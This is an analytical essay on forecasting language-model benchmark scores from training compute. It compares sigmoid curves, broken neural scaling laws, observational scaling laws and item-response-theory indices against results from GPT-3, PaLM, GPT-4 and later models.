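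| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4's score | Normalised score | Against the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (harder set) | grade-school science | 96.3% | 0.95 | above |
| HellaSwag | plausible endings | 95.3% | 0.94 | as expected |
| DROP | reading and arithmetic | 80.9 | 0.81 | below |
| WinoGrande | pronouns | 87.5% | 0.75 | below |

The normalised scores assume a maximum of 100 on every test. The average of the four was again right on trend. Finnveden had expected somewhat more, given three years of better algorithms and GPT-4's additional training after the main run, and said it was perhaps a little under trend. In the comments, Ethan Caballero, who helped develop a rival type of curve, objected that sigmoids do not accurately extrapolate neural network performance.

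### What a new loss formula did to the forecast

Between the first post and the third, Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that developers were training overly large models on too little text. Developers could therefore reach the same loss with less compute, so every forecast based on loss had to move earlier.

A commenter on the 2022 post overlaid several charts from the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, extended the lines and concluded that 10^25 FLOP would now achieve as much as 10^27 would have before. Finnveden replied that his extrapolation had never used the line in that chart, since he had already assumed that the amount of text would have to grow faster. He also noticed that the losses in the old and new formulas were hardly comparable. The two groups had measured them on different text, and only the newer formula has a floor, at 1.69. The formula he used in 2020 gives a loss of about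 1.06 at 10^28 FLOP.

A year later he had a workaround. For each GPT-3 model, he found the combination of parameters and tokens that, according to Kaplan and colleagues, would reach the model's measured loss with the least compute. He then entered those two numbers into the newer formula. This assumes that both groups trained models equally well when they used the same combination.

The average sigmoid through the GPT-3 and PaLM results reached 90% at about 10^28 FLOP on the old axis and at about 5 × 10^26 on the new one, a twentieth as much, although the benchmark scores were the same. PaLM accounts for much of the shift, because by the newer formula a better-planned run would match its loss with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24. This moved PaLM closer to GPT-3 on the axis, so the same improvement in scores took less additional compute. The curve therefore became steeper and reached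 90% at less compute.

The table below uses HellaSwag to compare this effect with that of the choice of curve. The scores of the eight GPT-3 models are normalised so that guessing (25%) is 0 and a perfect score (100%) is 1. For every model, each formula gives a predicted loss and the least compute needed to reach it. A straight line and a logistic curve, both fitted by least squares (the logistic curve on the log-odds), then predict when the normalised score will reach 0.90 and 0.95. Finnveden used measured losses, so his curves will differ somewhat.

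| Loss formula | Curve | Compute for 0.90 (FLOP) | Compute for 0.95 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | line | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | sigmoid | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | line | 6.5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | sigmoid | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

At 0.90 the choice of loss formula matters more than the choice of curve. Replacing the old formula with the new one divides the sigmoid's estimate by 6.5, while the sigmoid and line estimates differ by a factor of four under the old formula and little more than two under the new one. At 0.95 the curve matters more. The line and sigmoid estimates differ by a factor of 28 under the old formula and eight under the new one, while changing the formula divides the sigmoid's estimate by 18 and the line's by five. The loss formula is therefore the first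 concern when forecasting the middle of a benchmark's rise, but both choices are important when forecasting when it will be nearly solved.

GPT-4's result fits the sigmoids better than the lines. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the two lines predict normalised scores of 1.02 and 1.19, which are impossible. The sigmoids predict 0.92 with the old formula and 0.96 with the new one, and the actual score was 0.94. On this benchmark, at least, progress slowed before the maximum, as Finnveden had expected when he chose the sigmoid as his median guess.

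### How much "on trend" proves

An average can be on trend because the errors cancel out. GPT-4 was above the curve on one of four benchmarks and below it on two, and PaLM was off the curve in four of the categories that had one. Giving each benchmark equal weight, or leaving out SuperGLUE, would have produced a different average. Finnveden called the weighting totally arbitrary and trusted SuperGLUE far more than the Winograd tests. The results by category are better evidence, and they support the more modest conclusion that GPT-3's scores were a fair guide to the general level of the next models but not to which skills would improve fastest.

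Improvements in methods are harder to account for. The PaLM-2 report, as quoted in Willison (2023), attributes part of the gains over PaLM to careful data selection and more efficient architecture and training objectives. The sigmoids did not include such gains. If methods had become three times as efficient since 2020, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should have performed like a GPT-3-style model trained with 6 × 10^25, which would have put it visibly above the curve wherever the curve was still steep. If it landed on the curve instead, then the curve was too optimistic about scale and better methods made up the difference. This is the opposite of what Finnveden had guessed in 2020. The evidence is too weak to settle the question, though, because a threefold error in the estimated compute would hide the effect completely.

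Near the ceiling, even much larger errors in the compute estimate have little effect on the predicted score. On the HellaSwag sigmoid with the newer formula, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP should answer 93% of the questions correctly, and one trained with a hundred times as much compute should answer 99%. GPT-4's score of 95.3% is close to the prediction for any plausible estimate of its compute, but it would also be close to the predictions of many other curves that level off near 100%. Finnveden wrote of PaLM that benchmarks models have almost solved provide limited information, and that harder ones such as MMLU would be more informative.

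Leaked test questions could also have raised some scores. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have been too expensive. They found little effect on most results. If later models had seen more of these widely copied questions, their scores would have risen for reasons unrelated to compute.

Finnveden fixed his curves before PaLM existed, and when compute increased eightfold, average performance neither suddenly stopped improving nor jumped. This is evidence against the plateaus that *Predictions for GPT-N* had inferred from the same data. It is much weaker evidence that a logistic curve is the right shape, because a Gompertz curve or a power law in error with the same ceiling could have passed the same tests.

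### The benchmarks since GPT-4

Training runs should by now have reached the lower of the two compute forecasts. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would arrive in spring 2025, one with 100,000 times in 2028, and one with a million times around the beginning of 2030.

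GPT-4 used about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. It came within half a point of the human score on HellaSwag and missed fewer than 4% of the questions in the harder ARC set. On these two of the four benchmarks in the GPT-4 check, the forecast of "at least three orders of magnitude" was too cautious for real models, but about right with Finnveden's discount of one order of magnitude for better software. GPT-4 still had a quarter of the way to go on WinoGrande and a fifth on DROP, so the forecast had not yet failed for those two.

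There is no complete set of results on the eleven categories for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Developers have mostly moved to harder tests because scores this close to the maximum no longer distinguish strong models from one another. Researchers now use the old benchmarks mainly to study small training runs, such as those of Krajewski and colleagues. Finnveden also only guessed that the maximum is about five points above the human score, and a difference of a few points either way determines whether a model counts as near-optimal.

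The higher forecast, five to six orders of magnitude, may never get a fair test. It applied only if developers scaled up models like GPT-3 without changing much else, and Epoch AI notes that they have since turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. If a 2026 model answered every valid question in all eleven categories, that would show that near-optimal scores took less compute than Finnveden's median guess, but not how much compute a larger version of GPT-3 would have needed.

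## Broken power laws as a replacement for sigmoids

In a comment on Finnveden's 2023 post, Ethan Caballero, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, wrote that sigmoids do not accurately extrapolate neural network performance. He recommended a broken neural scaling law instead, a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends and includes the logistic curve as a special case. The formula outperformed the alternatives in its inventors' tests, but those tests are weak evidence against sigmoids, and an independent re-test gave mixed results.

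Finnveden replied with a simplified version of the method, which plots the gap between the maximum and actual scores with both axes logarithmic, finds the longest run of recent points that lie roughly on a line, and extends that line. He noted that this ignores slow bends that would continue beyond the data, and he doubted that his own points were clean enough for it. A practical alternative might be to fit a power law only to scores above about 50%. If so, he reasoned, Caballero's claim might mean that how fast models improve on chance does not predict how fast they approach the maximum, which he found plausible. Caballero pointed him to the fitting instructions in the appendix of his paper.

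A logistic curve assumes the opposite, since the same exponent governs both of its tails.

### The formula and its constants

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2023, write the law for one break as

error = a + b × x^(−c0) × (1 + (x/d1)^(1/f1))^(−c1 × f1)

Here x is the quantity researchers scale up, such as training compute, the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Each additional break multiplies the second term by another bracketed factor with its own c, d and f.

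| Constant | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | the limit that the error approaches as x grows |
| b | the height of the curve on a logarithmic chart |
| c0 | the slope of the first stretch, which is zero if models start out guessing |
| d1 | the value of x where the break occurs |
| c1 | how much steeper the curve becomes after the break |
| f1 | the width of the break: a small value gives a sharp corner, a large one a gradual bend |

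When x is far below d1, the bracket is close to 1 and the removable error falls as x^(−c0). When x is far above d1, the bracket is close to (x/d1)^(−c1), so the removable error falls as x^(−(c0 + c1)). If c1 is negative enough, the error rises after the break, so the formula can describe double descent, in which larger models do worse before they improve again. Without breaks, the formula is the ordinary power law with a limit.

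Caballero and his colleagues got the idea from astrophysicists, who already used such formulas to describe, for instance, the energies of cosmic rays. A formula with one break has six constants, and each additional break adds three. Caballero and his colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so only its extrapolations count as evidence for it.

### The logistic curve as a special case

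Suppose that the weakest models are guessing. Then c0 is zero, and on a scale where guessing is an error of 1, b equals 1 − a. With one break, the formula becomes

error = a + (1 − a)/(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(c × f)

A logistic curve with ceiling A, midpoint M and steepness B, turned upside down to show error instead of score, is

error = (1 − A) + A/(1 + (x/M)^B)

The two are identical if a = 1 − A, d = M, c = B and f = 1/B. In a logistic curve, c × f must therefore equal 1, so the final slope determines how sharp the bend is. The broken power law drops that condition, so its two tails can have different exponents. Just above chance, the score grows as x^(1/f), and near the ceiling, the removable error shrinks as x^(−c). This form needs only one more constant than a logistic curve with a free ceiling.

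The extra constant can make a large difference to a forecast. For example, a logistic curve might have a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint at 10^24 FLOP and a steepness of 0.5. A broken law with its break at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP can have the same ceiling and lower tail (f = 2) but half the final slope (c = 0.25). At 10^21 FLOP, the logistic curve gives a normalised score of 3.1% and the broken law 3.0%. At 10^22 FLOP they give 9.1% and 8.7%, but at 10^26 FLOP they give 91% and 78%.

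Fitting the broken law requires scores from the upper part of the curve, because the weak models' scores contain almost no information about c. Finnveden's rule of using only scores above 50% makes sense for this reason.

### The tests against four other formulas

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others, labelled M1 to M4, on scaling results that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had released, covering 20 language tasks and 72 image-recognition tasks. They fitted each formula to results from smaller training sets and checked its predictions against results from larger ones. In the table, a is again the limiting error, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each formula.

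| Formula | Equation | Best on language tasks | Best on vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | error = b × x^(−c) | 2 (10%) | 2 (3%) |
| M2 | error = a + b × x^(−c) | 1 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
| M3 | error = b × (1/x + d)^c | 2 (10%) | 7 (10%) |
| M4 | (error − a)/(chance − error)^α = b × x^(−c) | 0 (0%) | 10 (14%) |
| Broken law | as above | 15 (75%) | 50 (69%) |

M1 is a plain power law and M2 is a power law with a limit. M3 also levels off, at b × d^c, because its 1/x term approaches zero as x grows. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed M4, which adds a plateau at the chance level.

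M4 is the closest thing to a sigmoid in this contest. If α is 1, solving for the error gives

error = a + (chance − a)/(1 + x^c/b)

If α is 1, M4 is a logistic curve in the logarithm of x, with steepness c. If α is 0, M4 reduces to M2. For other positive values of α, the score initially rises above chance in proportion to x^(c/α), and the removable error near the limit shrinks in proportion to x^(−c), so M4 also allows different exponents in the two tails.

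That complicates Finnveden's explanation, because M4 should have done about as well as the broken law if separating the tails were all that mattered. Either other features of the broken law helped, such as a sloping start or a second break, or the difference came from how the researchers fitted the curves.

### How much the results say about sigmoids

M4's score of 0 out of 20 is limited evidence against sigmoids, because the fitted M4 curve often wasn't a sigmoid. On eight of the language tasks, its extrapolation error matches M2's in every printed digit, which suggests that the fit had set α to about zero. On one of the eight, the two tied for the best result, but only M2 was counted as the winner. The comparison did not include a plain logistic curve, so its accuracy on these tasks is unknown.

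Ten of the 20 language tasks also measure loss, for which forecasters rarely use sigmoids. The other ten measure error rates on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tests, and all use models with 262 million parameters, less than 1/600 as many as GPT-3. The horizontal axis is the amount of training data, so these results show how a small model's error rate changes as it is trained on more text. Finnveden wanted to know how performance changes when developers increase both model size and training data.

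The margins were also small. The measure of accuracy was the root mean squared log error, the typical gap between the logarithms of the predicted and actual errors. A value of 0.01 means that a prediction is off by about 1% of the actual value, or 0.8 percentage points if the model gets 80% of the questions wrong. Across the ten BIG-Bench tasks, the published figures average 0.007 for the broken law, 0.009 for M3 and 0.012 for M4. Counting wins exaggerates these differences, because even a tiny gap counts as a win. On one data-conversion task, for example, the broken law beat M4 with a value of 0.0064 against 0.0067.

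The broken power law's additional constants guarantee a closer fit to the points used for fitting, but they can easily make extrapolation worse, so predicting hidden results better is real evidence for the law despite them. The constants did hurt extrapolation in some cases. Six of the vision tasks used Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and a type of network called MLP-Mixer. On five of the six, the plain power law M1 extrapolated better than the broken law, whose errors there were between 0.15 and 0.21.

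*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with more data, including 192 curves showing how the loss of various language models changed as they trained on more text, and 16 double-descent curves. The table shows average extrapolation errors, where lower is better.

| Data | Best of M1 to M3 | M4 | Broken law |
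|---|---|---|---|
| Vision tasks (72) | 0.062 | 0.042 | 0.041 |
| BIG-Bench tasks (10) | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| Language-model training curves (192) | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Double descent (16) | 0.114 | 0.091 | 0.047 |

The broken power law was clearly best on double descent, which the other formulas cannot describe because they never change direction. On the vision tasks it practically tied with M4, and on BIG-Bench and the training curves it was the worst of the five.

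For BIG-Bench, the averages for M3 and M4 agree with those of Caballero and his co-authors, but the average for the broken law is more than twice as high (0.016 against 0.007). The difference probably comes from the fitting procedure. The original paper suggests holding back the last few points, trying different numbers of breaks and keeping the number that predicts those points best. A forecaster can use the same method to decide how many early points to discard. Lee and colleagues report that the code they received did not specify these choices and that they got no reply when they asked for clarification. They tried four versions, whose average errors on double descent ranged from 0.038 to 0.099.

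They may have used the method less skilfully than its inventors, or the inventors may have made choices that happened to suit these data. Either way, a forecaster who follows the published description cannot count on matching the published accuracy. In a separate 2025 comparison, covered later, a simple power law slightly beat the broken one.

The GPT-3 data are the most relevant to Finnveden's forecast. Caballero and colleagues fitted their law to the seven smaller GPT-3 models and predicted the scores of the largest, which was 13 times the size of the next largest. The predictions they show are accurate, but they chose these benchmarks because the scores varied little between training runs. They write that many other benchmarks would require considerably more than seven data points. Finnveden had eight models, so he could not have used the method Caballero recommended on many of his benchmarks.

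### The addition experiment

A broken power law can describe a break that has already happened. To test how early it could predict one, Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each size to reduce noise.

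Performance improved slowly up to a break at around 415 training examples, then followed a much steeper power law. The fitted formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the accurate forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest size used in the fit.

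They then removed the noise by treating the fitted curve as the truth and refitting the formula to exact values from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs. Accurate extrapolation still required points up to about 415, almost at the break.

This follows from the formula, because before a break the bracket differs from 1 by roughly c × f × (x/d)^(1/f), which is tiny if the break is sharp. For a break that makes the slope steeper by 2, the error at half the break point is already 56% below the first power law if the break is gradual (f = 1), but only 0.02% below if it is sharp (f = 0.1). Exact data would in principle still reveal the sharp break, but no real measurement is that precise, and fitting software can miss such a small deviation even in noiseless data.

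Caballero and colleagues conclude that no method currently exists for extrapolating past a sharp break well beyond the data. A broken power law includes only the breaks that the forecaster has found so far, so every forecast from one assumes that the last visible stretch of the curve will continue, just as a forecast from a sigmoid assumes that the curve is symmetric.

Lee and his co-authors accepted the same limit when they built their own forecasting method, a neural network trained on 1.6 million artificial scaling curves with randomly occurring breaks. For curves that only fell, however, they never had the network predict a break beyond the visible points, because almost anything could happen there. They also point out that a flat stretch may mean either that the model has reached its limit or that it is about to improve sharply.

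When the data already contain a sharp break, the points before it can be useless for predicting what comes after. This supports Finnveden's shortcut of extending the last straight stretch. But Caballero and colleagues show accurate forecasts from data with only one point beyond the last break. One point cannot determine a slope, so those forecasts must have used earlier points, and the shortcut would have failed in those cases.

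### Several variables at once

Developers rarely change only one thing. A new model usually has more parameters and more training text, and often different training settings too. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken law to several variables. For N parameters and T training tokens, the central term with one break can be written as

K = b × N^(−p) × T^(−q) × (1 + (N^r × T^s/d)^(1/f))^(−f)

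The break now occurs wherever N^r × T^s equals d. If r and s are both positive, a larger model reaches the break after fewer tokens. The full law adds separate terms for N alone and T alone, similar to the size and data penalties in the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues. Further terms describe the harm from repeating training data too often, or from poorly chosen settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters.

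The treatment of the chance level is surprising, given Caballero's earlier objection. Let R be the error that the other terms would give if nothing capped it. Leaving aside the limiting error, the law combines R with the chance level through reciprocals:

1/error = 1/R + 1/chance

If there is only one variable and no further break, R is a simple power law, b/x^c. Solving for the error then gives

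error = chance/(1 + (chance/b) × x^c)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of x. Caballero and colleagues report that transitions into or out of a flat region always seem to take this form, with the sharpness of the bend depending only on the change in slope. They found that a break between two sloping stretches needed a separate constant for sharpness. They demonstrated both points with small networks on simple tasks, which does not establish that language-model benchmarks follow the same rule. If the benchmarks do, a logistic curve describes a model's rise above chance well, and it fails only if the slope changes again later.

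The unified law had the lowest extrapolation error on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 vision tasks. The table shows the eight language tasks with two variables, model size and amount of training. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. The common-sense score averages the error rates of several tests, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The middle column gives the best result from simplified versions of the unified law.

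| Models and test | Formula by Hoffmann and colleagues | Best simplified version | Unified law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' models, loss | 0.017 | 0.0044 | 0.0038 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' models, LAMBADA | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Other transformers, loss | 0.072 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| Other transformers, LAMBADA | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.022 |
| Other transformers, common sense | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
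| Recurrent networks, loss | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Recurrent networks, LAMBADA | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Recurrent networks, common sense | 0.052 | 0.0115 | 0.0122 |

The ninth task varied the number of parameters, the number of tokens processed and the amount of distinct text. The unified law's error was 0.008, compared with 0.062 for an earlier formula designed for training on repeated data.

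The results for loss are the most impressive, because Hoffmann and colleagues developed their formula to predict loss and the unified law still cut its extrapolation error by a factor of four to nine. The benchmark results are harder to judge. The older formula has no term for chance-level performance, which puts it at a disadvantage on error rates, and simplified versions of the unified law often performed nearly as well. All of these comparisons are back-tests, and again none included a plain logistic curve.

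Fitting the law to several variables does not remove the limit seen in the addition experiment. Caballero and colleagues repeated the noiseless simulation with a puzzle on which a network makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. They found that the law could predict past a break only if some of the fitted points lay close enough to it. With two variables, however, there is more than one way to get points close to a break. If the break depends on both model size and training data, a small model trained for a long time may reach it before anyone trains a large one.

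## Sigmoid fits to published models from many developers

Most forecasters cannot train a family of models for curve fitting, so they rely on published scores from models that differ in size, data, architecture and training method. Sigmoids fitted to these scores predict the average over many tasks fairly well a short way ahead, but do much worse on some individual tasks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the broadest of these efforts, uses sigmoids only to convert ability into test scores, and its forecasts use a straight line.

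### Back-tests on 36 model sizes

David Owen's back-tests for Epoch AI used 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, including BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its harder tasks.

As Finnveden had done for PaLM, Owen estimated each model's loss from its size and amount of training text. He then calculated the model's "scaled compute", the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of size and text. Training Gopher, for example, took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is Gopher's scaled compute. The conversion corrects for a poor balance between size and text but not for better data or a better architecture, because neither enters the formula.

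He then fitted sigmoids to the weaker models' scores and used them to predict the stronger models' scores. For average scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, the mean error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating across one order of magnitude of scaled compute, and it grew with longer extrapolations. The method also needed models that had already made some progress on a benchmark, since a steep rise was hard to predict from weak models alone.

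Whether a 6-point error is small depends on the model's score. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and a steepness of 0.5, ten times the compute raises the score by 28 points around the midpoint. A 6-point error there is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of 1.6. At a score of 90%, the factor is three to seven, depending on the direction of the error.

Owen also predicted that, if trends continued, the BIG-Bench average would pass the human level, which he put at 80%, at a scaled compute of around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a roughly 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26. PaLM, one of the largest models whose size and training text were public, had a scaled compute of about 7 × 10^23. The central forecast was therefore nearly two orders of magnitude beyond PaLM's, about twice the distance at which he had measured the 6-point error.

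Single tasks were less predictable. Owen could predict more than half of them with an error below 10%, but the errors were large for a minority, particularly tasks scored by multiple choice. His predictions still beat chance and a simple baseline built from each task's average score. Averages across tasks are easier to predict because some of these errors cancel. If 25 tasks each had an independent error of 15 points, the error in their average would be about 3 points.

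### A claim that progress on single tasks is unpredictable

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (Alyssa Vance, 2022), published a year before Owen's results, was much more pessimistic. Using task scores from the Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM papers, Vance found almost no relationship between how much a task improved from a small model to a medium one and how much it improved from the medium model to a large one. For Gopher, gains up to the 7-billion-parameter model were uncorrelated with gains from there to 280 billion, on both BIG-Bench and MMLU. For PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion.

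Vance found the lack of correlation hard to explain. If some tasks were easier to learn than others, fast improvement should continue, making the correlation positive. The correlation should be negative if the scores were mostly noise, because a lucky result for the medium model would make the first gain look too large and the second too small. The two effects could cancel, but Vance thought they were unlikely to do so every time.

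Several commenters blamed noise anyway. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, and the benchmark's developers advised against drawing conclusions from single subjects. A score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Vance answered with a simulation in which heavy noise produced a negative correlation, not zero. Another commenter replied that a correlation near zero would then mean there is just enough signal to offset the noise.

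A short calculation supports that reply. Let V be the variance between tasks in their true gains, and s² the variance of the noise in one score. If each task's true gain is the same in both steps, then

correlation = (V − s²)/(V + 2s²)

The correlation is −0.5 with no signal and 1 with no noise. It is exactly zero only if V equals s², but it stays between −0.2 and 0.2 for any V from 0.5 to 1.75 times s². With about 60 tasks, chance alone moves the measured correlation by about 0.13 in either direction. The cancellation that Vance considered implausible therefore only has to be approximate. The formula also fits one reader's observation that the correlation was negative among the smallest Gopher models, where scale had hardly begun to help.

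Other commenters proposed that each task follows its own sigmoid, with its own midpoint. One gain then predicts the next only if the medium model is on the steep part of the curve. Gopher's last step was a fortyfold increase in parameters, which is enough for a task's score to start rising and level off between two models. This could produce a near-zero correlation between successive gains in percentage scores, even without noise.

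It does not fully explain the data, though. In log-odds, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is a straight line, so tasks with steeper curves should gain more in both steps. Vance repeated the Gopher analysis with log-odds and still found no correlation between the gains in the two steps. Sigmoids could account for that only if the scores were noisy, the ceilings differed between tasks, or the small models were still guessing, as they were on MMLU.

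Vance used earlier gains in score to predict later ones, taking three models at a time, while Owen predicted the scores themselves from a longer series of models. Scores are easier to predict, because if models already get 70% on a task, later models are unlikely to get only 30%. Owen attributed the pessimism of earlier analyses to the small number of models they used. But some tasks in his own results did not follow any sigmoid, so Vance's complaint could still be valid.

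### Predicting one test from others

Scaled compute can be calculated only for models whose size and training text are known. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this limit by using the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks in place of compute.

They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

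| Component | Largest weights | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | school mathematics 0.55, MMLU 0.45, HellaSwag 0.38 | general ability |
| 2 | HellaSwag −0.62, school mathematics 0.43, programming 0.40 | reasoning |
| 3 | programming 0.83, school mathematics −0.35 | programming |

With S1, S2 and S3 for a model's values on the three components, the score on a new task is

score = h/(1 + e^−(w1 × S1 + w2 × S2 + w3 × S3 + a))

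The fit estimates the constants w1, w2, w3 and a from models that already have scores on the new test. The ceiling h is restricted to values between 0.8 and 1, so the curve cannot level off at a falsely low score. Its fitted value was 1 in most cases.

The second stage reintroduces compute. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9), but the slopes differed greatly. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the first component for Meta's Llama 2 models and only 0.13 for its older OPT models. A single curve fitted to both families against raw compute would blur these trends, so Ruan and colleagues expressed every model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

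They also tested the method on agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, for instance by using software tools. They fitted the sigmoid to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They report that the predictions were precise and that programming ability mattered most. The predictions did not require GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has never published. They also found that 10 to 20 well-chosen models were enough to reproduce many of their results, which reduces the amount of evaluation needed.

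But the prediction required GPT-4's scores on the ordinary benchmarks. It used an existing model's results on some tests to predict that model's results on others. Forecasting what the next model will be able to do would require first predicting the next model's components.

In this method, benchmark scores are linear in the components, and the components are linear in the logarithm of compute. The second relation cannot hold indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%. For Llama 2, ten times the compute would add about 29 percentage points on school mathematics through the first component alone (0.52 × 0.55), so a model that starts at 50% would pass 100% before its compute had grown a hundredfold. Once strong models get nearly everything right on the eight standard tests, the components no longer differ much between them, and the forecaster has to replace the tests with harder ones.

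### The upper edge of the scores

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted sigmoids to the best scores at each level of compute, because an average trend is of limited use to a developer who wants to know how good a model they can build on a given budget. They combined about 5,000 published results, mainly from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, with their own tests of 2,400 more models. The horizontal axis is the compute used to train the base model, excluding the later stages (post-training) in which developers teach it to follow instructions or solve problems. All models built on the same base therefore share one position on the axis.

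Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models exceed, rather than the highest single score, because a few results are always outliers. They chose the curve with the lowest total penalty, where each point by which a model lies above the curve adds 0.98 and each point by which it lies below adds 0.02. The resulting curve has about 2% of the models above it.

They split the leaderboard results into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked each curve against the period that followed. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. An I-spline is a flexible curve that can only rise, and the version used here includes the sigmoid as a special case. The coverage error is the typical gap between 98% and the share of models that lay below the curve.

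| Curve | Penalty, same period (× 1,000) | Penalty, next period (× 1,000) | Coverage error, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant, ignoring compute | 5.35 | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| A constant for each range of compute | 4.01 | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| I-spline | 4.00 | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.08 | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the sigmoid had the lowest coverage error on later models. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a useless horizontal line at 100% would score slightly better. Every model would fall below the line, so its coverage error would be exactly 2.0 points. The penalty, unlike coverage error, rises when a curve is far too high. The sigmoid's merit here is that it matches the penalty of the more flexible I-spline with fewer constants. Its penalty is about a fifth lower than that of the constant prediction, which ignores compute.

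The test also does not measure how well the curves extrapolate to more compute, because Zhang and colleagues compared each curve with later models only where the two periods' compute ranges overlapped. They were testing whether the edge stays in place as methods improve.

The edge mostly stayed in place on four benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, the science questions of GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The coverage error on each stayed within 2 points from one period to the next. The edge rose on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. More of the new models than expected scored above the old curve on these two, most clearly in the earliest comparison.

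On most tasks, the old curves still lay above the best results from the newly tested models, some of which were released as late as March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where the best results had risen above the old curve, mostly for models with a lot of compute.

"Stable" here means stable over short periods, most of which lasted three months. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the upper edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test between the earliest and latest dates in their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, one of the stable benchmarks. Some of this rise comes from more training compute rather than a shift in the curve, because small models now train on far more text than they used to. Even so, a developer should be wary of using one of these curves years later.

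Post-training probably explains much of the difference between tasks. Base models were already close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and instruction following, so better post-training had more room to raise scores on those tasks. A sigmoid in base-model compute has no term for post-training, and a forecaster notices the improvement only when new models start to score above the curve.

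### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index is meant for trends too long for any single benchmark to show. To put models and benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing, called item response theory, which compares students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the basic formula:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

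Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use dates or training compute.

Models evaluated on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 90% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one. The log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39, so the difficulties are 3.58 units apart. A stronger model that scores 60% on the harder benchmark has log-odds of 0.41 and is therefore 1.79 units more capable. It should score about 98% on the easier benchmark, even if it has never been evaluated on it.

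The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well within a narrow range of ability and poorly outside it. A test with questions of mixed difficulty covers a wider range but has fewer questions at each level, so its measurements are noisier.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. The original analysis used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI has since expanded the index to 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

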